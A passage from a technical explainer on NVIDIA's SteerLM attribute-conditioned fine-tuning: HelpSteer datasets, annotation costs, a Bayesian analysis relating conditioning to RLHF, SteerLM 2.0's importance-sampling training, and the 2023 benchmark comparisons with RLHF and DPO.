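At run time, the application inserts the score line after the user's message, so the user doesn't have to see it. For their tests, Dong and colleagues set quality and helpfulness to 9 and everything else to 0. NVIDIA's *SteerLM Llama-2 13B*, the first SteerLM model that the company released, comes with the same settings in its sample code:

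`quality:9,toxicity:0,humor:0,creativity:0,violence:0,helpfulness:9,not_appropriate:0`

A developer who wants a funnier assistant changes `humor:0` to `humor:9` and leaves the other scores unchanged. Because every answer has its own score line, an application can also change the settings during a conversation. NVIDIA's sample code stops the output if the model starts to write `quality:`, presumably because a model trained on so many score lines may sometimes write one of its own.

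### What changed for HelpSteer

For the 70-billion-parameter model in HelpSteer, Wang and colleagues made the pipeline shorter and changed how the prediction model works. In place of a model that writes digits, they used one that outputs numbers directly. They took the model's internal vector at the end of the text and added a regression head, a small final layer that turns the vector into one number per attribute. With $h(x,y)$ for that vector and $v_k$ for the human rating on attribute $k$, the loss for one answer is, up to a constant,

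$$\sum_k \left(w_k \cdot h(x,y) + b_k - v_k\right)^2,$$

where $w_k$ and $b_k$ are the weights of the head for that attribute. In HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues describe this design with a mean squared error loss. A prediction of 3 for an answer rated 4 now costs 1, while a prediction of 0 costs 16.

Wang and colleagues say only that the regression model worked better. This is probably because squared error takes the order of the scores into account, which the digit-writing loss did not. But squared error also favours the average, so if half the raters would give an answer 2 and half 4, the best prediction is 3. When ratings are noisy, predictions bunch toward the middle, so the chat model will probably be trained on fewer answers labelled 0 or 4 than the raters gave, even though users will mostly ask for those scores.

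Wang and colleagues trained the prediction model on Open Assistant and HelpSteer together, after rescaling the Open Assistant scores to run from 0 to 4. The combined data had nine labels, but no answer had human ratings for all nine, since nobody had rated the Open Assistant answers for correctness or the HelpSteer answers for humour. After training on both, the model could predict all nine for any answer.

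Wang and colleagues then dropped HH-RLHF and trained the chat model on Open Assistant alone. They used HelpSteer's answers only to train the prediction model, which scored the Open Assistant answers. The chat model learned what `correctness:4` means from those scored answers. HelpSteer's many summarising and extraction prompts could therefore improve the labels but could not give the chat model more training on those tasks.

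Wang and colleagues also left out step 4 because it had brought minimal gains in early trials. They used a 13-billion-parameter prediction model for the 70-billion-parameter chat model because they had found little benefit in a bigger one. But for HelpSteer2, they trained larger prediction models, with 70 billion and 340 billion parameters, and the 340-billion-parameter model did better on RewardBench.

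The default settings also changed, to 4 for every attribute except creativity, humour and toxicity, which stayed at 0. If we take the rating guidelines literally, `complexity:4,verbosity:4` is a request for expert vocabulary and a particularly long answer to every question. Both values are far above the HelpSteer averages of 1.44 for complexity and 1.53 for verbosity. When Wang and colleagues trained a SteerLM model with HelpSteer2, whose answers were about three times as long, setting both to 2 gave better results. A developer who upgrades has to choose the settings again, because the same number does not mean the same thing in both versions of the model.

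### What NVIDIA released

NVIDIA also released *Llama2-70B-SteerLM-Chat*, the HelpSteer chat model, and *Llama2-13B-SteerLM-RM*, the prediction model that supplied its labels. Developers can use the prediction model on its own to score any conversation. NVIDIA trained a later model, *Llama3-70B-SteerLM-Chat*, with HelpSteer2 and Daring-Anteater, a set of about 100,000 conversations written mostly by other models.

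NVIDIA's *Nemotron-3-8B-Chat-4k-SteerLM* is smaller but has a much longer score line, with 17 scores and a language code. One of the scores is for hate speech, which Dong and colleagues had dropped because there was no reason to adjust it.

The training code is in NeMo-Aligner, an open-source toolkit that also supports PPO and DPO. NVIDIA's tutorial, *Model Alignment by SteerLM Method*, covers the HelpSteer version, again without step 4. *NeMo-Aligner* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports timings that help in judging the claim that RLHF is slow. With 96 GPUs and a 70-billion-parameter model, one PPO step took 53.7 seconds, including 35.8 seconds generating answers. SteerLM avoids that generation unless the developer chooses to run step 4. But the same PPO step took 372 seconds without NVIDIA's faster generation software, so better engineering had already removed much of the slowness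 that SteerLM was supposed to avoid.

Shen and colleagues also reduced the computing power needed to train SteerLM, which Dong and colleagues had listed as a limitation because the method updated every weight. They used LoRA, a technique that freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones, in this case 89 million instead of 70 billion. LoRA cut the minimum number of GPUs from 32 to 8 and made training about five times as fast on the same hardware. The score on MT-Bench, a test that GPT-4 grades out of 10, fell from 7.54 to 7.43, which Shen and colleagues regard as within the noise. NVIDIA stopped actively maintaining the NeMo-Aligner toolkit in May 2025 and now directs users to its successor, NeMo RL, according to Ecosyste.ms' *nemo-aligner*, an entry in an index of open-source software.

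### Are ratings cheaper to collect than comparisons?

Dong and colleagues also argue that ratings scale better than pairwise comparisons, and they estimate that annotation for SteerLM costs roughly a tenth as much as for RLHF. They assume that RLHF needs a comparison of every possible pair, which makes 6 to 36 pairs for the four to nine answers per prompt in InstructGPT's data. RLHF developers also have to keep collecting comparisons as the model improves, whereas Dong and colleagues say SteerLM needs only one round of collection.

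The pair counts don't get anywhere near a factor of ten. With $k$ answers there are $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, which is $(k-1)/2$ times the number of ratings. That is 1.5 times for four answers and 4 times for nine, and it would take 21 answers per prompt to reach ten. InstructGPT's labellers also ranked their answers, and someone sorting answers does not need to compare every pair, because if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. The last column shows how many comparisons a careful sorter needs at most:

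| Answers per prompt | Answers to rate | All possible pairs | Comparisons needed to sort them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 9 | 9 | 36 | 19 |

NVIDIA's researchers used the same shortcut to evaluate SteerLM against other models. Both Dong and colleagues and the HelpSteer team had volunteers rank three answers at a time, then counted each ranking as a set of pairwise wins.

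RLHF doesn't need a full ranking either. Each HH-RLHF comparison has two replies, and rating two replies takes more judgements than comparing them. A HelpSteer rating also consists of five scores, so four answers need 20 scores, while comparing every pair takes 6 comparisons. The comparisons outnumber the scores only above 11 answers per prompt. Counting scores probably exaggerates the work, since a rater who has read an answer carefully can give it five scores quickly. But someone ranking answers also has to read each one, so reading time does not favour ratings.

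HelpSteer2 made rating much more expensive. Wang and colleagues found in early trials that agreement between raters was crucial, so they used at least three raters per answer and filtered out about half of the annotations. If the released data kept three sets of scores for each of its 21,362 answers, NVIDIA must have paid for about 128,000 sets, or six per released answer. The original estimate was therefore too optimistic in assuming one rating per answer. Comparisons also need several raters, because people disagree about those too, so this does not make ratings worse than comparisons.

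Dong and colleagues say that each answer gets its score independently, on an absolute scale. HelpSteer2's raters also stopped working this way. They scored two answers to a prompt one after the other, which is close to comparing them and attaching scores.

Regardless of cost, ratings have the advantage that a `correctness:3` is supposed to mean the same thing for every prompt, unlike a Bradley-Terry reward, so it can go into a score line. Developers can also turn ratings into preferences. To train a DPO model, Wang and colleagues treated the answer with the higher helpfulness score as the preferred one, which gave them 7,221 pairs from roughly 10,100 prompts. The two answers tied on the remaining prompts, so for nearly three in ten prompts the ratings did not show which answer people would have preferred.

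Within a year of HelpSteer, NVIDIA was collecting new ratings on answers from stronger models, despite the claim that SteerLM needs only one round of data collection. Wang and colleagues explain that datasets such as Open Assistant, HH-RLHF and HelpSteer need updating as language models improve. Dong and colleagues had counted the same need for fresh data as a drawback of RLHF.

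## What does a rating-conditioned model learn, and how does SteerLM 2.0 correct it?

SteerLM trains its chat model on answers preceded by their scores, and the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the proportions in that data. If a third of the `quality:9` answers to some type of prompt were jokes, a perfectly trained model would answer such prompts with a joke a third of the time when a user set quality to 9. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, splits these proportions into two simpler quantities.

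### The ideal conditioned model

Let $x$ be the prompt, $y$ an answer and $a$ the requested scores. Then

$$P(y\mid a,x)=\frac{P(a\mid x,y)\,P(y\mid x)}{P(a\mid x)}.$$

$P(y\mid x)$ is the prior, meaning how often this answer follows the prompt when nobody specifies any scores. $P(a\mid x,y)$ is the chance that the answer gets the scores $a$. The denominator is the same for every answer, so it only makes the probabilities add up to 1, which leaves

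$$P(y\mid a,x)\propto P(a\mid x,y)\,P(y\mid x).$$

The ideal model therefore starts from the answers it would give if no scores were requested and reweights each one by its chance of receiving the requested scores. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derived the same formula for the family of methods that includes Decision Transformer.

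Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. Answer A is common and poor, B is middling, and C is good but rare. A user asks for an answer with the top rating.

| Answer | Prior | Chance of a top rating | Product | Probability after the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.53 |

The products add up to 0.30, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The request makes C more than twice as likely, but A still appears one time in six. The answers get a top rating 53% of the time, up from 30% without the request. So in this example even a perfectly trained model misses the requested score nearly half the time.

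SteerLM users request several scores at once, and the formula stays the same when $a$ is a list. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies it to a list of returns to handle several objectives together. If the five ratings were independent once the answer is fixed, $P(a\mid x,y)$ would be the product of five probabilities, one for each rating. An answer with a 0.8 chance of matching each requested score would then match all five 33% of the time. If one of those chances fell to 0.1, the figure would drop to 4%.

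### The same formula in RLHF

RLHF maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible model for this objective is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,P(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $P(y\mid x)$ is now the starting model and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof takes one line. Solving this equation for $r$ and substituting it into the objective gives

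$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,P)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The term $\beta\log Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is zero only when its two distributions are identical, so the maximum is at $\pi=\pi^*$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for agents that act over many steps.

If the reward is $\log P(a\mid x,y)$ and $\beta$ is 1, the exponential cancels the logarithm and $\pi^*$ becomes the ideal conditioned model. Conditioning on a score therefore has the same target distribution as RLHF whose reward is the log-probability that the answer gets that score.

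The equivalence also works in the other direction. *BRAIn* (Pandey, Nandwani and colleagues, 2024) conditions on the event that an answer is good. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two answers' rewards is the log of the ratio of their chances of being good. So the target of RLHF with a Bradley-Terry reward, when $\beta$ matches that reward's scale, is the starting model's distribution over answers, conditioned on the answer being good.

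RLHF developers can choose $\beta$, whereas conditioning fixes it at 1. With the log-chance as the reward, a general $\beta$ gives $P(y\mid x)\,P(a\mid x,y)^{1/\beta}$, so a smaller $\beta$ tilts the model harder toward answers that fit the request. For the three answers above:

| Setting | A | B | C | Chance of a top rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior, no request | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 30% |
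| $\beta=1$ (conditioning) | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 53% |
| $\beta=0.5$ | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 69% |
| $\beta=0.25$ | under 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 79% |
| No penalty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 80% |

The last row shows what Korbak and colleagues call distribution collapse, where the model gives only the highest-scoring answer. This is a problem when the reward is imperfect or users want variety.

RLHF developers use values of $\beta$ far below 1. For PPO on the HelpSteer2 ratings, Wang and colleagues rescaled the reward to a standard deviation of 1 and set $\beta$ to 0.003. At that setting, a reward gap of 0.01 standard deviations multiplies an answer's odds by about 28, so the theoretical optimum is close to collapse. They trained for only 64 steps, presumably stopping well short of the optimum, so the result depends on training length as well as the formula.

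A developer can also change the strength of the tilt after training. *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) did this for simulated control tasks by training one network with and without a "good action" label and combining its two predictions at run time. Strengthening the tilt improved performance up to a point, after which performance fell. SteerLM users can choose the target scores but not how strongly those scores influence the model.

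With the log-probability reward, when a user asks for `verbosity:2`, an answer loses reward for being either too long or too short. RLHF rewards usually only increase as the answer improves, and the reward that Wang and colleagues used for PPO combined helpfulness, correctness and coherence but left out length. An RLHF developer could use a reward with a peak, but would have to choose the peak before training.

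### The direction of the KL divergence

SteerLM and RLHF also approach their targets differently. SteerLM's supervised training minimises the forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$, which averages over the target distribution $P$. RLHF minimises the reverse KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$, which averages over the answers of the model $Q$. Both are zero when the model matches the target exactly, so the difference matters only when the model cannot match it.

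Suppose the target gives probability 0.49 to each of two good answers and 0.02 to a bad one, but a limited model can only either spread its probability evenly over all three or put 0.98 on one good answer and 0.01 on each of the others.

| Compromise | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Concentrate on one good answer | 1.58 | 0.63 |

Supervised training favors the even spread, so the model gives the bad answer a third of the time. RLHF slightly favors concentrating on one good answer, which almost eliminates both the bad answer and the other good one. *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (2025) gives this as the reason SFT does worse than RLHF at alignment, since users care more about getting a good answer than about seeing every type of good answer. The argument is plausible, but it depends on how limited the model is, and a 70-billion-parameter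 model may be able to match the target much more closely than this toy model.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the forward direction as preserving less of what the model already knew, because SFT moves probability away from old behaviour to cover the new target.

### When conditioning fails

Brandfonbrener and colleagues worked out when a model that conditions on a requested return actually achieves it. They consider tasks with $H$ steps and a reward between 0 and 1 at each. If $f$ is the requested total and $J$ the average total that the ideal conditioned model gets, then

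$$f-J\;\le\;\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the smallest chance, over all starting situations, that the recorded data contain the requested total, and $\epsilon$ is the chance that an action leads to something other than its usual result. The theorem also requires consistency, meaning the requested total must fall by each reward as it is received.

SteerLM's raters score a finished answer, so a whole answer counts as one action and $H$ is 1. Consistency then holds automatically, because there is no later step for the request to be inconsistent with. The best-known weakness of these methods, that they cannot stitch together the best actions from different runs, does not apply either, because each run has only one action. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this weakness with three recorded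 runs that total 75, 80 and 81. A conditioned model can be asked for 81, but it cannot combine actions from different runs to get more. The conditions that still matter are $\alpha$, which concerns rare scores, and $\epsilon$, which concerns noisy ones.

**Rare scores.** The requested scores have to occur reasonably often in the data for each prompt, because a model learns little about top-rated legal answers even from many top-rated recipes. Five attributes with five levels each make 3,125 possible combinations of scores, and the nine attributes of the 2023 model make nearly two million, most of which have no examples.

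Brandfonbrener and colleagues also give a bound for models trained on limited data. For a single action, and with the same mix of prompts in training and use, the model's average score falls short of the ideal conditioned model's by at most $\sqrt{2L}/\alpha$, where $L$ measures how far the trained model is from the ideal one and $\alpha$ is the share of answers to a prompt that have the requested score. If $L$ is 0.01 and half the answers have the requested score, the loss is at most 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. If only one in twenty does, the bound is 2.8, which is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 1. Real networks can do better than this bound because they learn from similar prompts and neighbouring scores.

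They also tested a simulated object that had to reach the centre of a plane, using recordings of a biased random walk as training data. When a ring of negative rewards surrounded the goal, hardly any recorded run had a positive total reward, and the conditioned models never learned to get one. The models did well when the reward rose gradually toward the goal, because the data then contained a range of useful totals.

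**Requests out of reach.** Some prompts are so hard that the model has no answer worth a 4, the highest rating a user can request. The formula does not account for this because it depends only on the ratios between the answers' chances of getting the requested rating. If the three answers in the first table had chances of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.008, the model would still give them with probabilities 0.17, 0.30 and 0.53. It would get the top rating about once in 190 tries, and the user could not tell from the output that the request had failed. If no answer could get the requested scores, $P(a\mid x)$ would be 0 and the formula would be undefined, so the theory cannot predict what a real network would write.

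**Noisy scores.** Two of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples involve a single decision, and both translate easily into ratings. In the first, a careful answer always gets a 3. A guess is right one time in twenty, and it gets a 4 when right and a 0 when wrong. A model asked for a 4 will always guess, because only guesses got a 4. Its average rating is 0.2, so the user would have done much better by asking for a 3.

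In the second example, no requested rating reliably produces the good answer. The good answer makes up 5% of the data and gets the top rating 95% of the time, while the bad answer makes up the other 95% and gets the top rating by mistake 5% of the time. Each accounts for half of the top-rated data, so a model asked for the top rating gives the bad answer half the time. A stronger tilt, with $\beta=0.5$, would raise the share of good answers to 95%.

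SteerLM's predicted labels fix much of this, because the same answer always gets the same score. The HelpSteer version would give the guess its average score of about 0.2, never a 4. Conditioning then works as a filter that keeps the answers whose predicted score, rounded to a whole number, matches the request. But the request is now for a predicted score, so the chat model inherits the prediction model's mistakes.

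### Why plain SteerLM does not enforce the scores

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the original method does not explicitly make the model's answers match the requested scores. The loss measures only how well the model predicts existing answers. Nobody scores what the model itself writes after `correctness:4`, so training does not penalize the model for an answer that deserves a 2.

The score line may also have little effect on the loss. The prompt and the opening words of an answer reveal much of what comes next, and the score line adds information mainly where answers to similar prompts have clearly different scores. Daring Anteater, the 2024 training set, consists mostly of good answers and offers little such contrast, so a model can get a low loss on it while making little use of the scores.

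Another weak point is the prior $P(y\mid x)$, which in plain SteerLM is whatever mixture of answers the dataset contains. Training also has no penalty to keep the model near its starting point. When Abadal Lloret and colleagues built their own SteerLM for dialogue, its answers had very high perplexity, meaning that the SFT model gave them very low probability, while a DPO model stayed close to SFT. Their version differs from NVIDIA's in some details, but it shows that conditioning does not automatically preserve a model's earlier behavior.

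Dong and colleagues' optional last step, training on the chat model's own relabelled answers, did not push the model away from answers that did not match the request either.

### How SteerLM 2.0 works

SteerLM 2.0, which Wang and colleagues introduced with HelpSteer2, uses Bayes' rule to build the ideal distribution explicitly and trains the chat model toward it. An SFT model trained on Daring Anteater without scores supplies the prior, $P(y\mid x)$. The reward model supplies $P(a\mid x,y)$, but it outputs a single number for each attribute, such as 3.3, so Wang and colleagues first had to convert that number into a probability for each rating from 0 to 4.

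**From a score to probabilities.** They divide the predicted score by 4 to get a value $r$ between 0 and 1, and use a Beta distribution, a standard family of curves on that interval, with

$$\alpha=24r,\qquad \beta=24-24r.$$

(These are the distribution's usual parameters, unrelated to the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ above.) The curve's mean is $r$, and the probability of each rating is the area under its part of the curve. The total of 24 controls the width and was chosen to match the spread of ratings in the training data. For a predicted score of 3, it gives a standard deviation of about 0.35 points.

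Wang and colleagues do not list the boundaries between ratings. If each one lies halfway between whole numbers, so that everything above 3.5 counts as a 4, the chances of a 4 are:

| Predicted score | Chance of a rating of 4 |
|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.1% |
| 3.0 | 6% |
| 3.33 | 32% |
| 3.5 | 56% |
| 3.67 | 80% |

The chances of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8 in the earlier example correspond to predicted scores of roughly 3.1, 3.3 and 3.7. Raising the predicted score by 0.6 points therefore makes an answer eight times as likely after a request for a 4. Conditioning fixes the strength of the tilt at $\beta=1$ in RLHF terms, but the narrow curve makes that tilt fairly steep. For verbosity, an answer with a predicted score of exactly 2 has a 78% chance of being rated 2, while one with a predicted score of 3 has a 9% chance.

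They also do not state how to combine the five attributes into one probability. Multiplying the five probabilities is the obvious way, but an answer that does badly on helpfulness usually does badly on correctness too, so multiplying would penalise the same fault twice.

SteerLM 2.0 training minimises the forward KL divergence from the ideal distribution to the chat model. Wang and colleagues point out that this would be ordinary SFT on answers with score lines if the training data already followed the ideal distribution. Plain SteerLM is therefore the special case in which the data do follow it. They generally do not, so SteerLM 2.0 has to sample from the ideal distribution indirectly, because direct sampling is impossible.

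Its solution is importance sampling, which draws from a convenient distribution and corrects for the difference with weights. The plain SteerLM model, written $Q'$, generates ten answers to each of 20,000 Daring Anteater prompts. Each answer $y_i$ gets the weight

$$w_i=\frac{P(a\mid x,y_i)\,P(y_i\mid x)}{Q'(y_i\mid a,x)},$$

which is large if the ideal model would give the answer much more often than $Q'$ does. Dividing each weight by the sum over the ten answers gives normalised weights $w'_i$ that add up to 1.

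**The baseline.** Training on these weights alone would make every sampled answer more likely, including the bad ones, because no weight is negative. Pandey and colleagues, whose approach SteerLM 2.0 borrows, identified this problem and corrected it by subtracting a second set of weights. With $Q_\theta$ for the model in training, these are

$$b_i=\frac{Q_\theta(y_i\mid a,x)}{Q'(y_i\mid a,x)},$$

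normalised in the same way to $b'_i$. The model's weights then move in the direction

$$\sum_i (w'_i-b'_i)\,\nabla_\theta\log Q_\theta(y_i\mid a,x),$$

which makes an answer more likely if $w'_i$ is larger than $b'_i$ and less likely if it is smaller.

Suppose that plain SteerLM learned only part of the ideal shift and, when asked for the top rating, gives the three answers from before, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Suppose also that a sample contains each answer once. Training starts from $Q_\theta=Q'$, so every $b'_i$ is 1/3 at first.

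| Answer | Prior × chance of a top rating | $Q'$ | $w_i$ | $w'_i$ | $b'_i$ | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.125 | 0.12 | 0.33 | −0.21 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.257 | 0.25 | 0.33 | −0.08 |
| C | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.640 | 0.63 | 0.33 | +0.29 |

Training makes C more likely and the other two less likely. Without the baseline, the pushes would be 0.12, 0.25 and 0.63, so even the poor answer A would be pushed upward. $b'_i$ changes as the model changes, and once the model gives the answers with the ideal probabilities of 0.17, 0.30 and 0.53, the two sets of weights are equal and the push is zero. The method therefore settles at the ideal distribution instead of collapsing onto C.

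Pandey and colleagues tested how much the baseline matters by training a 7-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's dialogue prompts. The reward model scored the trained model's answer above the reference answer for 95.4% of prompts with the baseline and 58.3% without it. On summaries of Reddit posts, the figures were 95.2% and 61.1%. The same reward model guided training and scored the answers, so these numbers measure how well the method optimises its target, not how good the answers are. The method improved with more samples per prompt up to eight and then levelled off, which suggests that ten is enough.

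DPO is a closely related method. Pandey and colleagues prove that their method becomes DPO when it draws two answers from the starting model and gives all the weight to the one with the higher reward. SteerLM 2.0 compares ten answers at once and takes into account the size of the differences between them.

The approximation is weak for real answers because $P(y_i\mid x)$ and $Q'(y_i\mid a,x)$ are products over hundreds of tokens, so small differences build up. If two 350-token answers get the same predicted scores, but the log ratio between the SFT model and $Q'$ differs by 0.01 per token between them, one answer's weight will be 33 times the other's. That is more than the gap in weight between predicted scores of 3.0 and 3.67, so wording could affect the weights more than quality does. Pandey and colleagues averaged the log-probabilities over tokens, which prevents such extremes, but the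 formula in HelpSteer2 uses the probability of the whole answer.

Wang and colleagues also sampled the ten answers with settings that favour likely tokens and exclude the least likely ones. If they then divided by the model's ordinary probabilities, the correction is only approximate. Because the weights add up to 1 for each prompt, training still strongly raises the probability of the best of ten poor answers. This should improve the model but cannot guarantee that its answers ever reach the requested score.

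After training on the first 200,000 answers, Wang and colleagues used the improved model to generate a new set and trained again. The reward model and the formula for the target stayed the same. The second round helps because the improved model's answers are closer to the target, which makes the weights less extreme.

This brings back some of the work that SteerLM was meant to avoid. NVIDIA's developer guide, *SteerLM 2.0*, lists three log-probabilities to store for each answer, one each from the reward model, the SFT model and the plain SteerLM model. Developers can compute them before training starts, so they don't have to keep the other models in memory as they do with PPO. But they must first train all three models, and the guide's sample command for a 70-billion-parameter model uses 256 GPUs.

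### One target set of scores

In the full theory, training covers many different combinations of requested ratings. Wang and colleagues wanted a model that gives good answers by default, so they trained SteerLM 2.0 toward a single combination: 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 2 for complexity and verbosity. After two iterations, it scored 8.28 on MT-Bench, slightly above plain SteerLM's 8.17.

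With only one set of target scores, the score line is the same in every training example, so the model can lower its loss by improving its answers in general, whether or not it uses the scores. SteerLM 2.0 as tested therefore resembles RLHF with a fixed reward, $\log P(a\mid x,y)$ for one choice of $a$, plus a score line left over from the earlier training.

The reported scores don't show whether the added training made the model follow requests for other attribute settings more closely, less closely or about as well as before. For instance, after training toward `complexity:2`, the model might respond to a request for `complexity:0` with answers closer to 2 than before. Checking this would require running the same prompts at many settings and measuring each attribute separately.

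It would probably also be harder to train the model to follow unusual requests. For an expert question with `correctness:4,complexity:0`, plain SteerLM might write ten answers without producing one that is both accurate and simple enough for a child. The weights apply only to answers that $Q'$ writes, so the method depends on the original model already following the request some of the time.

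## Did SteerLM beat RLHF in the 2023 experiments?

NVIDIA published two comparisons of SteerLM with RLHF in 2023, and SteerLM came first in both. In the first, Dong and colleagues compared their 43-billion-parameter model with other developers' existing chatbots. In the second, Wang and colleagues trained one pretrained model, Meta's Llama 2 70B, in several ways.

These models and benchmarks are now of historical interest. *Llama 2-70B*, a page from the AI research group Epoch AI, ranks the model 214th of 248, level with the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The experiments still matter as evidence about the training method.

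### The Vicuna test

The Vicuna benchmark has 80 single-turn prompts covering general knowledge, counterfactual history, role-play, long documents, coding and maths. For each prompt, Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4 to score two models' answers from 1 to 10. GPT-4's scores depend partly on which answer comes first, so they ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the scores. They then expressed each model's total over the 80 prompts as a percentage of the total for the reference model, ChatGPT-3.5.

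They also turned the scores into wins, losses and ties between every pair of models and calculated Elo ratings from them. Elo is the rating system used in chess, where a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of about 64%. The table lists the models in order of average answer length.

| Model | Training method | Average length (characters) | Score relative to ChatGPT-3.5 | Elo from GPT-4's scores |
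|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteerLM 43B | SteerLM | 1,906 | 104.2% | 1139 |
| SteerLM 13B | SteerLM | 1,719 | 102.6% | 1110 |
| Guanaco 65B | SFT | 1,648 | 102.4% | 1065 |
| Vicuna 13B | SFT | 1,417 | 99.2% | 1001 |
| Open Assistant 30B | SFT | 1,280 | 93.2% | 935 |
| Open Assistant 30B | RLHF | 1,219 | 94.2% | 925 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | RLHF | 1,193 | 100% | 1023 |
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI) | RLHF | 842 | 90.1% | 800 |

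SteerLM beat ChatGPT-3.5 by about a third of a point per answer, 8.2 to 7.9. It beat the open RLHF model by much more, but that model was a weak opponent. RLHF had hardly improved it over the SFT version of the same 30-billion-parameter model, and may have made it slightly worse. The SFT version's total of 610 is 96.6% of ChatGPT's 631.5, not the reported 93.2%, so either the totals or the percentage must be a misprint. If the totals are right, the SFT version did better than the RLHF version, as it also did on Elo. Dong and colleagues take the small difference between the two as a sign of how hard it is to make RLHF work. They may be right, but SteerLM's win over this model is little evidence of what well-executed RLHF can do.

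The pretrained models differed too. SteerLM 43B started from an in-house NVIDIA model pretrained on 1.1 trillion tokens, while the Open Assistant and Guanaco models started from Meta's LLaMA, pretrained on 1.4 trillion. Dong and colleagues argue that Guanaco should have had the advantage, because it is larger, had more pretraining and also learned from Open Assistant data. In a further test with smaller versions of both, SteerLM beat Guanaco at every comparable size. This is a good argument that SteerLM makes better use of the same ratings than SFT on the top-rated answers. But because Guanaco is an SFT model, the comparison is not evidence about RLHF.

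Dong and colleagues recruited 12 volunteers with a university education and a coding background for the human evaluation. Each volunteer ranked answers to 20 of the prompts without knowing which model had written which answer. This limited the test to three models, so the researchers chose those that had done best in the GPT-4 evaluation, which left out the smaller SteerLM. SteerLM 43B got an Elo rating of 1040, ChatGPT-3.5 got 981 and Guanaco got 977. SteerLM 43B's lead over ChatGPT-3.5 corresponds to an expected win rate of 59%.

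The 95% intervals overlap heavily (951 to 1126 for SteerLM and 897 to 1070 for ChatGPT). Dong and colleagues recalculated the ratings 10,000 times because the result depends on the order in which the comparisons enter the formula. The intervals probably reflect that order more than the uncertainty from having only 80 prompts and 12 raters, so they are a poor guide to whether SteerLM's lead is real.

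### Which step did the most?

Dong and colleagues tested what each part of SteerLM contributed by starting with plain SFT on all the Open Assistant answers and changing one thing at a time.

| Training of the 43B model | Score relative to ChatGPT-3.5 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT, no scores | 79.7% | |
| Human scores in front of each answer | 96.2% | +16.5 |
| Only the 3,400 answers with the top quality score | 98.1% | +1.9 |
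| Scores from the attribute prediction model | 102.7% | +4.6 |
| HH-RLHF and identity questions added | 103.7% | +1.0 |
| Extra training on the model's own answers | 104.2% | +0.5 |

Adding the scores accounted for two thirds of the total gain of 24.5 points. However, the starting point was very low, because plain SFT trains the model to imitate the bad answers along with the good ones. The table also leaves out the obvious comparison for SteerLM, which is plain SFT on only the best answers.

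The third row comes closest. All 3,400 answers in that run had the same quality score, so the quality label gave the model no information, and the run mostly tested the effect of discarding the rest. It did slightly better than the second row, so up to that point, discarding the poor answers worked at least as well as labelling them.

The predicted scores changed this. Dong and colleagues report a gain of 4.6 points over the run with 3,400 answers. But they trained their final model on every Open Assistant conversation, so the run with predicted scores presumably used the full set too. If so, the fair comparison is with the run that used human scores on the same answers, which reached 96.2%, and the gain is 6.5 points. The evidence that labelling answers beats discarding them rests on this result, and it would be stronger if Dong and colleagues had also tried discarding answers by predicted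 quality.

With Open Assistant data alone, SteerLM scored 102.7%, just above Guanaco's 102.4%. The last two steps are also small enough that chance could explain them. GPT-4's scores changed by no more than 0.2% when it regraded the same answers, but a second training run would have produced different answers, and Dong and colleagues do not report one.

### The Llama 2 70B test

Wang and colleagues removed the biggest flaw in the first comparison by starting every model from Llama 2 70B. They trained an SFT model on the Open Assistant answers without scores. From that model they trained one version with RLHF, using PPO and the HH-RLHF comparisons, and two with DPO, one on HH-RLHF and one on Open Assistant. They trained SteerLM on the same Open Assistant answers as the SFT model, with nine scores in front of each. They also included Llama 2 Chat, Meta's own RLHF model, which was trained on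 1.4 million private comparisons.

The main test was MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades answers to 80 two-turn questions from 1 to 10. The test of factual accuracy was TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions with true and false answer options and measures the share of its probability that a model puts on the true ones.

| Model | Source of ratings or preferences | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA | Average length (characters) | GPU-hours |
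|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteerLM | Open Assistant and HelpSteer | 7.54 | 0.561 | 1,193 | 1,536 |
| RLHF | HH-RLHF | 7.21 | 0.504 | 832 | 7,168 |
| DPO | Open Assistant | 6.98 | 0.502 | 835 | 1,024 |
| DPO | HH-RLHF | 6.94 | 0.502 | 788 | 2,048 |
| Llama 2 Chat | Meta's private comparisons | 6.86 | 0.528 | 1,351 | Not published |
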